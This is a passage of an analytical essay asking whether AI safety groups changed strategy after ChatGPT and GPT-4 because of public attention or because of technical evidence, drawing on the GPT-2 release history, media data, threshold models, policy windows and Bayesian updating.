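# Public attention and technical evidence as causes of change in AI safety strategy

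## Five AI releases and how visible each one was

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. The people in the field work at research institutes, charitable foundations, campaign groups and the companies that build the systems. Between 2016 and 2023, five releases showed marked advances in what AI could do: AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Safety groups made only limited changes to their advocacy and policy work after the first three, but their public campaigning, funding plans and dealings with governments changed a great deal after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

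People disagree about why the later systems had so much more effect. One explanation is that the public had started to pay attention, and another is that the technical evidence had become too strong to set aside. Evidence and attention may also have affected strategy in different ways, or existing money and organisations may have been the main cause. Choosing among these explanations requires separating what a system could do from how many people noticed it, because the two did not rise together.

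*Capability evidence* is information about what AI systems can do, such as a model's results, a measured skill, or a trend in performance as developers add data and computing power. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, although users can notice a striking change even when a benchmark score rises only slightly. *Public salience* is how much attention the public and the media give a subject. Searches, news coverage, polls and the number of people using a product all measure it, but they can give different results. A *strategy shift* is a lasting change in how an organisation divides its money, staff or public effort between kinds of work. Grants, budgets and staff lists over several years reveal such a shift. A funder that publishes an essay expressing alarm but keeps making the same grants has not shifted its strategy.

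### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and earlier programs had played only at the level of good amateurs. DeepMind trained neural networks to propose promising moves and to estimate who was winning, using records of human games and then games the program played against itself. A search procedure combined the proposals and estimates to choose each move. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade.

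Nobody outside DeepMind could use AlphaGo, and it could only play Go. But people could watch it play, and DeepMind put the audience at more than 200 million, much of it in East Asia, where governments also noticed.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained on 8 million web pages. The length and coherence of its prose were new. Given a two-sentence opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a story with a plausible biologist from a university in La Paz. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and on familiar subjects about half the attempts were reasonable.

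The model could also do tasks it had no specific training for. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and the human score was above 92%. The model was well behind specialised systems at summarisation and translation.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and published a version less than a tenth of the size, citing the risk that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found several motives. Staff had been generating fake news stories with GPT-2 and were alarmed at how good they were. A senior employee told him that the decision was also symbolic,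 because researchers who did not start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low would not be ready when the stakes were high. OpenAI also had a competitive reason, since a Google team had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application of its own work and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

In May 2019 OpenAI called the policy *staged release*. It would publish a family of models in order of size, leaving time after each to study how people used it. That month it released a model of about 350 million parameters and gave selected partners access to the larger ones. It released a 774-million-parameter model in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it reported a Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times*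 articles. OpenAI released the full model in November and had by then seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August model's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10.

Other researchers had meanwhile been reproducing the model that OpenAI was withholding. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 with about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google and meant to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy talked to him but did not quite persuade him to hold it back. He was persuaded by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group in Berkeley, who argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that a habit of caution would matter for far more powerful systems later. Leahy did not publish his model, which turned out to be weaker than GPT-2. Two graduate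 students at Brown University published an equivalent model in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. Shevlane judges OpenAI's policy a partial success, since it took four to seven months before a malicious user could have downloaded something comparable.

The press coverage caused a separate dispute. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, and many researchers took this as a bid for publicity. One complained on Twitter that reporters couldn't resist an "AI is scary" story. Nine months later, The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) still mentioned the danger in its headline, though OpenAI's announcement had not used those words.

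Critics had two serious arguments about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers should publish and when. First, the field progressed in small steps, so it was hard to say which step was dangerous. One researcher noted sarcastically that GPT-2 beat the previous best model by only 0.8 on one standard measure of word prediction. Second, withholding a model also kept it from people who might build defences. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made this argument with Grover, its own fake news generator, and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email. The team at first kept that version off the open internet, however, and several companies, including some that thought OpenAI's fears were exaggerated, did the same with their own models.

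A few institutions took up the debate. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, began a project with OpenAI on what researchers should ask themselves before publishing. Salesforce worked through those questions before its release but kept its answers confidential. OpenAI also testified to the US Congress about synthetic media in June 2019. Nearly all of this concerned how laboratories should share their work, and little of it reached people outside research, technology journalism and a few policy offices.

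People still disagreed years later about what GPT-2 had shown about capability. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI came to describe its handling of the model as disproportionately cautious and based on an expectation that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that no part of the decision had rested on that expectation and that releasing the model in steps was just what the company now recommended.

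### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a larger advance than GPT-2, but OpenAI tried to draw less attention to it. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and training it took more than a hundred times as much computation. Its new ability was *few-shot learning*. A user could type a description of a task with an example or two, and the model would attempt the task. With no further training, it translated French and German into English about as well as models built for translation, and it answered common-sense questions about the physical world with 83% accuracy, better than any earlier system. Readers generally could not tell its news articles from real ones.

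OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post. A senior employee told Shevlane that the aim was a "really big, dull paper", heavy with graphs, because staff worried about drawing attention to progress towards human-level AI. In June OpenAI began selling access through an *API*, an interface that lets other software send text to the model and get text back. This let the company vet developers and cut off those who broke its rules. But API access also ended the quiet launch, because in mid-July early users began posting demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Searches for the model's name peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper.

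### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Anyone with an account could type a question in ordinary language, follow it up, and ask for corrections. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and the company used the rankings to reward the model for the kind of reply people preferred. It had already used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions.

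Developers could already use close relatives of ChatGPT before its release. The name GPT-3.5 was new to them because OpenAI had not previously announced the series (AIwire, 2022). But in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman added that the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

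ChatGPT is the most informative of the five cases because attention to AI rose enormously while the underlying capability, as a specialist would measure it, barely changed. People who had already used GPT-3.5 through the API had little reason to change strategy in December 2022 if technical evidence alone drives strategy, but strong reason to if attention drives it.

The comparison has limits. For members of the public who had never seen a language model, ChatGPT was both a news event and new evidence about capability. It was also a real improvement in usability, and people interviewed by MIT Technology Review credited its conversational training with a large effect. The period in which the effects of attention could be separated from those of new technical evidence was also short, because GPT-4 arrived only fifteen weeks later. For some insiders there was no such period, because OpenAI had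 finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and let outside testers try it before ChatGPT launched.

GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, increased both AI capability and public attention. It accepted images as well as text. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar examination, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it at once, developers could join a waiting list for the API, and Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot was already running on it.

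### How much attention each release drew

News coverage of AI was growing before any of these language models existed. Several studies place a steep rise between 2014 and 2016, so it is hard to say how much AlphaGo itself contributed to the interest around it. At least one study of British and American outlets found that coverage declined after 2018, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have appeared in a quieter period.

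*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. It covers 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the *Times of India*. After duplicates and irrelevant pages were removed, 5,846 articles that mentioned AI remained. The abstract says media attention increased tenfold, but the counts in the body of the paper show a smaller rise, from an average of 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it, a little over six times as many. The average number of AI mentions per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8, which makes about eight and a half times as many mentions overall. "More than sixfold" is a safer figure than tenfold for the increase in coverage.

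That figure excludes sites behind paywalls, such as the *New York Times*, and is based on articles collected through Google, which may favour recent pages and so inflate the later half. The second period runs to the end of May 2023, so it includes the release of GPT-4 and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training larger systems. On most sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name. This ties much of the surge to the product, but it does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of GPT-4's.

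The coverage also became more negative. Ryazanov and his co-authors had two people read 400 sentences that contained language of risk or danger, half from each period. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Fraud and cheating accounted for much of the change, and vague warnings about AI in general roughly doubled. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that most concerns safety groups, stayed at about 1.9% of the total. Their number rose from 15 to 100 only because the total number of articles grew.

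Search data point in the same direction but are less precise. Ryazanov and colleagues report that Google searches for AI after the launch were several orders of magnitude higher than the year before, but Google's index runs only from 0 to 100 and can't measure a difference that large. The timing of the increase is more useful than its size. Searches jumped immediately after the launch, whereas searches for GPT-3 didn't rise until two months after its release, when people posted demonstrations.

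Tweet counts allow a rough comparison of the public attention GPT-3 and ChatGPT received. In July 2020 Shevlane downloaded about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 from the eleven days around its peak, though he wasn't certain that Twitter had given him all of them. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) gathered 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries over the nine weeks after its launch. ChatGPT's daily average over those nine weeks was around ten times GPT-3's daily average around its peak. The data were collected differently, so this ratio is meaningful only as an order of magnitude.

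Rauchfleisch and his co-authors treat the launch of ChatGPT as a *focusing event*, a sudden and widely seen event that puts a subject on the agenda of the public and policymakers at the same time. They suggest that it drew more attention than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, because more jobs involve writing than drawing, machine-written text is harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave the product credibility. They also found that opinion on Twitter became more negative mainly because the people who joined the discussion later were more sceptical, while early enthusiasts largely kept their views. Their description of the launch as a carefully engineered spectacle is less convincing, since team members told MIT Technology Review that they hadn't wanted to oversell a modest update. Fortune reported that more than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, a number Facebook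 took ten months to reach.

Poll results changed more slowly. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the Pew Research Center asked American adults how much they had heard about AI, and 26% said "a lot". That figure rose to 33% in August 2023 and 47% in June 2025. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%, then slipped to 50%. Concern in December 2022 was almost the same as in 2021, so it rose some time after ChatGPT's launch, during months that also included the release of GPT-4. These figures suggest that Americans entered 2026 far more aware of AI than at the end of 2022, but no more worried than in the summer of 2023.

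The size of the rise in attention therefore depends on the measure. News coverage grew sixfold in half a year, while the share of people who had heard a lot about the subject rose by seven percentage points. Anyone claiming that strategy followed public attention has to specify whose attention. The table below compares the five releases on both measures. Its descriptions of size are judgements, and each entry gives the basis for them.

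| Release | Who could use it | Size of technical advance | Size of public attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Nobody outside DeepMind | Large, in a single game. Judgement from the match result and experts' earlier expectations | Large, especially in East Asia. Judgement; the audience figure is DeepMind's own |
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Anyone able to run the code, at first only in a small version | Moderate. Judgement from benchmark scores and samples of text | Small, mostly researchers and the technology press. Judgement without a count |
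| GPT-3, May to July 2020 | Developers whom OpenAI admitted | Large. Judgement from test results and a hundredfold increase in scale | Small to moderate, with a short peak. Judgement from measured searches and tweets |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone with an account, free of charge | Small compared with GPT-3.5. Judgement from the accounts of OpenAI staff | Very large. Judgement from measured news, searches, tweets and users |
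| GPT-4, March 2023 | Paying subscribers, Bing users and developers from a waiting list | Large. Judgement from examination scores | Very large. Judgement, since the news counts do not separate it from ChatGPT |

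## The view that strategy follows public attention

ChatGPT drew enormous attention to AI but offered specialists little that they could not already have tried through OpenAI's API. The attention view holds that safety groups had avoided public campaigning because it looked futile, embarrassing or even dangerous, and that they changed course when the public began to listen. Its defenders can accept that technical results shaped what people in the field believed, but they argue that these beliefs alone seldom led anyone to campaign.

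### The fire alarm argument

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain why people who can see a danger so often fail to act. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. A MIRI researcher later persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire, although most people would say it is there to inform them of one. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire, and smoke under a door is a much better sign. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out for an alarm. He argued that they do so because the alarm creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People who get up when the alarm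 rings can be sure that the others heard it too and won't think less of them for leaving.

Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI would only ever produce ambiguous evidence that human-level AI was close. Critics can answer any impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer can play chess using methods that don't carry over to anything else. AlphaGo impressed him more because its techniques were more general, but he admitted that anyone could argue the opposite in public. At one conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, panelists tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun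 test on which GPT-2 later set a record. Researchers this unsure about the next two years were unlikely to agree, all at once, that human-level AI was close.

He also offered readers a way to examine their own motives. Someone who gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

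Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work at once, since no alarm was coming. He expected that any general panic would be set off by something like a Hollywood film and would be unrelated to how near AGI really was. The attention view agrees with him about what an alarm does but holds that one could sound. His own essay offers some support for this, since it mentions two events that were not technical advances, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's tweet about it. He compared the tweet to a rock thrown through the *Overton window*, the range of positions that people can state in public debate without being dismissed.

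ChatGPT came closer to an alarm than a book or a tweet could. Yudkowsky had listed a machine that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" among the signs that would convince sceptical scientists, and he assumed that such a machine would already be an AGI. ChatGPT gave many people that impression within weeks. Experts still disagreed about how near AGI was, as he had expected. But anyone who raised the subject with a journalist or an official could now assume that the listener had tried ChatGPT or at least heard of it, and the listener could assume the same of everyone else.

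### The smoke-filled room

The psychology behind the argument comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a social psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened.

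Within four minutes, 75% of the people working alone had reported the smoke, but only one of the eight groups of three (12%) had. By the end, with smoke filling the room, three of the groups had reported it. In another condition, each participant sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and only 10% of those participants reported it.

If each member of a group had behaved like a person alone, the chance that all three stayed silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one person should have spoken up in 98% of groups, but someone did in only 38%. Eight groups is a tiny sample, but later work supports the general finding. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which CNM summarises, Fischer and colleagues found that people helped less when others were present.

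Two later findings complicate the comparison with AI. Fischer and his colleagues found a smaller bystander effect when the need for help was plain. If the same holds for AI, sufficiently clear technical evidence could move people without public alarm, and the attention view would apply only while the evidence is ambiguous. Stalder corrected a miscalculation in an older meta-analysis and found that, when bystanders had limited means of communicating, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each member of the group was less likely to act, but the number of people more than made up for this. A few people warned about AI throughout the 2010s, so the lack of a first speaker cannot explain why hardly anyone followed them.

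The experiment also doesn't show what people were thinking. Yudkowsky thought they were worried and hid it. The textbook describes *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The difference matters for AI safety because people who hide a worry can act as soon as it becomes respectable, whereas people reassured by their colleagues have to change their minds first.

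### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubted that alarms work this way even for fires. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm was also ringing, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed put. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite seeing smoke and hearing alarms. Grace suggested that people leave buildings mostly because an authority will make trouble if they don't, because the noise is unbearable, or because they were asleep and the alarm woke them.

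Grace also questioned whether embarrassment about fear explains the original result. The participants who had stayed in the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had taken it for steam, smog or, in two cases, "truth gas". They said they had paid little attention to the others. People find it just as hard to be the first to dance, or to correct a professor's equation, where nobody would accuse them of being afraid. She thought a general reluctance to stand out might explain the result better.

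In her alternative, concern spreads gradually. Someone remarks on a smell, a second person agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person who leaves makes it a little easier for the next to leave. She noted that scientists' concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms) grew this way, starting with a few worried people and without any moment when everyone agreed. So learning that no alarm is coming is no reason to assume that concern won't grow in time.

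One reader commented on *Beyond fire alarms* at the forum LessWrong that Grace had shown only that alarms are rare. The reader argued that this rarity could itself be the problem, since it leaves societies without any means of creating common knowledge about most risks. That seems right, but it does not undermine her history of the ozone layer.

Much of Grace's essay nonetheless supports the attention view. She argued that people build alarms, and that "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem" was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because a famous physicist had taken responsibility for the judgement. She also observed that a worried person does better to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. A demonstration gives the speaker evidence to point to. GPT-3 was poorly suited to this in 2020 because OpenAI decided who could use it, whereas ChatGPT was free and a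 doubter could try it on the spot.

### How a cascade starts without a change of mind

Grace's idea that one departure makes the next easier can be expressed mathematically. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on circumstances as well as convictions.

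Suppose ten people all believe, equally firmly, that AI could cause a catastrophe and that someone should campaign about it. Each will speak in public only after a certain number of other people have, and their thresholds are 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody speaks, and an outsider would think the whole group unconcerned.

Suppose a public event makes the subject less strange to talk about, without teaching anyone anything new about the danger. Each person now needs one fewer companion before speaking. The person who needed one companion now needs none and speaks. The person who needed two now needs only one, so they speak too. Everyone else still needs at least three, so no one else speaks. A larger event that lowers every threshold by two has a completely different result.

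| Event | Thresholds afterwards | People who have spoken, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| Small, lowering each threshold by one | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, then no more |
| Larger, lowering each threshold by two | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

Granovetter wrote the rule as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by round *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when everyone willing to act at the current level of participation has acted. His example was a crowd of 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and all 100 end up rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window and the other 99 would look on. Granovetter therefore warned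 against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. By the same reasoning, the quiet about AI safety after GPT-3 is weak evidence that people were unworried, and the noise of 2023 is weak evidence that they had just become worried.

Political scientists have used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A trivial event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then bring down a regime that looked secure. In *Now out of Never*, on the East European revolutions of 1989, he added that people who hide their views mislead one another and themselves about the chance of success.

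Safety groups had a reason to keep quiet besides embarrassment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that worked as quietly as it could because it feared publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, according to the article, since Bostrom's bestseller partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. After ChatGPT, keeping quiet no longer prevented much, because the subject was public whatever safety groups did and companies were already racing.

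The weakness of threshold models is that they fit almost any outcome. Nobody measured the thresholds of AI safety researchers in 2022, and a historian who knows the outcome can always choose thresholds that produce it. Kuran similarly observed that a revolution nobody foresaw looks inevitable afterwards. Showing that a cascade happened requires records of what people believed before they spoke.

### Kingdon's policy windows

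To explain why governments respond to a cascade of public concern, defenders of the attention view can turn to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government to study why officials take up some subjects and ignore others that are just as serious.

Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem because an indicator worsens or a disaster strikes. In the second, specialists draft proposals and argue about them, often for years, and discard any that look unworkable or unaffordable. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A *policy window* is a limited period in which a proposal that was politically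 out of reach has a chance of adoption. It opens when there is a pressing problem or a political change, and advocates must connect a problem, a proposal and favourable politics before it closes.

Supporters of a proposal often have it ready before officials care about a problem it could solve. Supporters of urban mass transit in the United States presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then, during the oil shortages of the 1970s, as a way to save energy. A policy window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when the event that opened it fades from the news, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

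Kingdon's account offers a practical reason for a safety group to follow public attention. Before ChatGPT, a charity might reasonably have judged that a dollar spent on lobbying would achieve less than a dollar spent on research, however near it thought AGI was. Charitable funders would say that policy work had low *tractability*, meaning that extra effort would produce little progress. Public attention made that effort more productive, and groups had reason to hurry because the policy window might close. This explanation does not depend on anyone having been embarrassed. But Kingdon's account also limits the attention view, because attention opens a window only for people who already have a proposal ready.

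### The campaigns of spring 2023

The advocacy began in earnest sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch, with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers reported on it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also called for independent audits, new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

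The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, and Steve Wozniak of Apple. The letter had over a thousand names when reporters first wrote about it and eventually more than 30,000, though pranksters forged some of the early signatures and the institute had to start checking them. No major laboratory paused. In April the institute published a paper with seven policy recommendations, the kind of worked-out proposal that Kingdon thought a policy window required.

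Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. In *TIME* on 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Speaking out had become less risky, but when a reporter put his argument to the White House press secretary within days, people in the briefing room laughed.

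On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time it appeared, including Bengio, his fellow prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not demand a pause or any particular law, which made it much easier to sign than the March letter. The organisers explained that many experts found it hard to voice such concerns. They meant the statement to "create common knowledge" of how many shared them, and so were in effect trying to build the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never exist.

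The same month, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht to organise street protests. This effort was smaller but may have been a sharper break with the past, because established safety groups had avoided such protests. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It demanded an international treaty to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could show that those systems were safe.

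This sequence has some features of a cascade. The people who signed the March letter took a position that was hard to take publicly. Two months later, Hinton and the heads of the three laboratories, who had not signed it, endorsed an easier one. In the meantime, PauseAI had held street protests demanding a halt. But beliefs also changed during this period. Hinton said that recent systems had changed his view of how soon AI might overtake people, and the March letter used GPT-4's capabilities as its threshold. Someone who thinks that technical evidence drove strategy can explain these ten weeks almost as easily.

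### Earlier scares that changed little

If alarming news changes strategy, the headlines about GPT-2 should have changed it in 2019, yet safety groups carried on much as before.

A defender of the attention view can reply that the GPT-2 headlines reached few people beyond the technology press and did not make alarm respectable. Many researchers mocked OpenAI for seeking publicity, so a colleague who was thinking of speaking up had reason to expect the same treatment. In the ten-person example, GPT-2 resembles the small event, after which a couple of people speak and the rest stay silent. This reply works only if attention is measured separately from changes in strategy. Otherwise, a defender could call attention sufficient whenever strategy changed and insufficient whenever it did not, which would explain nothing. Tweet counts provide a rough separate measure, and they show that ChatGPT drew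 far more attention than even GPT-3, which was more widely discussed than GPT-2.

AlphaGo is a harder case for this view to explain. The match had an enormous audience, and it came soon after Hawking and Musk had publicly warned about AI. In October 2017, the MIRI newsletter that announced Yudkowsky's essay also noted that Hillary Clinton and Vladimir Putin had voiced worries about the technology. Yet no wave of campaigning followed. The best available explanation is that much of AlphaGo's audience was in East Asia, far from most safety groups, and was watching a board game. Viewers could not use the program or easily imagine it in their own jobs. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the amount of attention matters less than what people are attending to.

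### Whether advocates followed the attention or made it

Advocates also produced much of the attention they are supposed to have followed. The pause letter, the *TIME* article and the extinction statement were all major news. When Yudkowsky listed events that had shifted opinion before 2017, he named a book, a tweet and a respected professor's public support, all of which came from people who wanted to shift opinion.

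The dates are partial evidence that campaigners did not cause the surge in public attention. Searches for AI jumped immediately after ChatGPT's launch, nearly four months before the pause letter, and OpenAI did not release the chatbot to help safety campaigners. The Future of Life Institute had also published an open letter in January 2015, signed by Hawking and Musk, that asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial. It attracted thousands of signatures and helped bring in research money, but coverage was far below the level of 2023. If campaigners could attract public attention whenever they wanted, they would presumably have done so earlier.

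Campaigners could, however, redirect public attention. Ryazanov and his co-authors found in their news counts that coverage of AI grew without any greater focus on AGI. ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, and campaigners then had to interest them in extinction. A threshold model allows for this, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so. But it also means that a graph of coverage and campaigning rising together through the spring of 2023 cannot show which caused the other. Better evidence would come from periods when attention changed for reasons that campaigners did not control.

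Such periods can show that the attention view is wrong. If it is right, strategy should have begun to change between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, even at organisations whose staff already knew what GPT-3.5 could do. A large technical advance that the public ignores should leave budgets and staffing roughly unchanged. The hardest test is a decline in attention. In Granovetter's simple model, nobody who joins ever leaves, so a cascade alone gives no reason to expect a reversal, and organisations with staff and multi-year grants shrink slowly. But if public attention makes campaigning respectable and lobbying worthwhile, advocacy and policy work should, after some delay, fall when attention falls and recover when it recovers, even if AI systems improve steadily.

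## The view that strategy follows technical evidence

On the evidence view, safety groups changed course because ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced them that dangerous AI was nearer than they had thought, and the public attention these systems drew at the same time was a side effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the pause letter, so the campaigns of 2023 followed a technical advance as closely as they followed the publicity. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why GPT-3, also a large advance, changed strategy so little. The best answer is that strategy can change suddenly after beliefs have shifted gradually.

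### How equal evidence can have unequal effects

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. A person starts with a probability that the belief is true, then compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The larger the ratio of the first to the second, the more the probability should rise. Evidence that is equally likely either way should leave the probability unchanged, even if it looks impressive.

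Suppose a safety group puts the chance of human-level AI within 15 years at 20%, so that it arrives by then in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. A laboratory then announces a striking result, which the group would have expected in 80% of those 20 futures and 40% of the other 80. The result therefore occurs in 16 of the 20 and 32 of the 80. Once the group discards the futures without the result, 48 remain. Human-level AI arrives within 15 years in 16 of them, so the group's estimate rises to 33%.

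A second result of the same strength occurs in 80% of those 16 futures and 40% of those 32, or 12.8 in each case, so the probability is now 50%. The calculation is shorter using odds, because each result doubles them, from 1:4 to 2:4 and then to 4:4.

If the group will change its strategy once the probability passes 40%, the first result has no visible effect and the second has a large one. An outsider who saw only the group's budgets would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the first result and that the second was much stronger evidence.

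A group can calculate the threshold. Suppose a given sum spent on policy work does five units of good if human-level AI is near and none if it isn't, because officials will have forgotten the advice by the time it matters. The same sum spent on research does two units of good either way. If *p* is the probability that human-level AI is near, policy work is the better choice when 5*p* > 2, or when *p* is above 40%. A group whose estimate rises from 20% to 33% is much more worried, but research is still the better choice.

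The example assumes that the two results are independent, meaning that the first would not help predict the second for someone who already knew whether human-level AI was near. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from the same company and the same line of work, so people who had seen GPT-3 had more reason to expect GPT-4. If that made the second result only 1.3 times as likely when human-level AI was near as when it was not, the group's probability would reach only 39%, and its strategy would not change. The example also assumes that the group's members share one probability and revise it correctly, and that the threshold stays fixed. If friendlier politics lowered the threshold to 30%, a group at 33% would change its strategy without having learned anything new about AI. A sharp threshold also suits an organisation's decision whether to campaign in public better than it suits a funder's budget, which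 can be moved a tenth at a time.

### Evidence already expected

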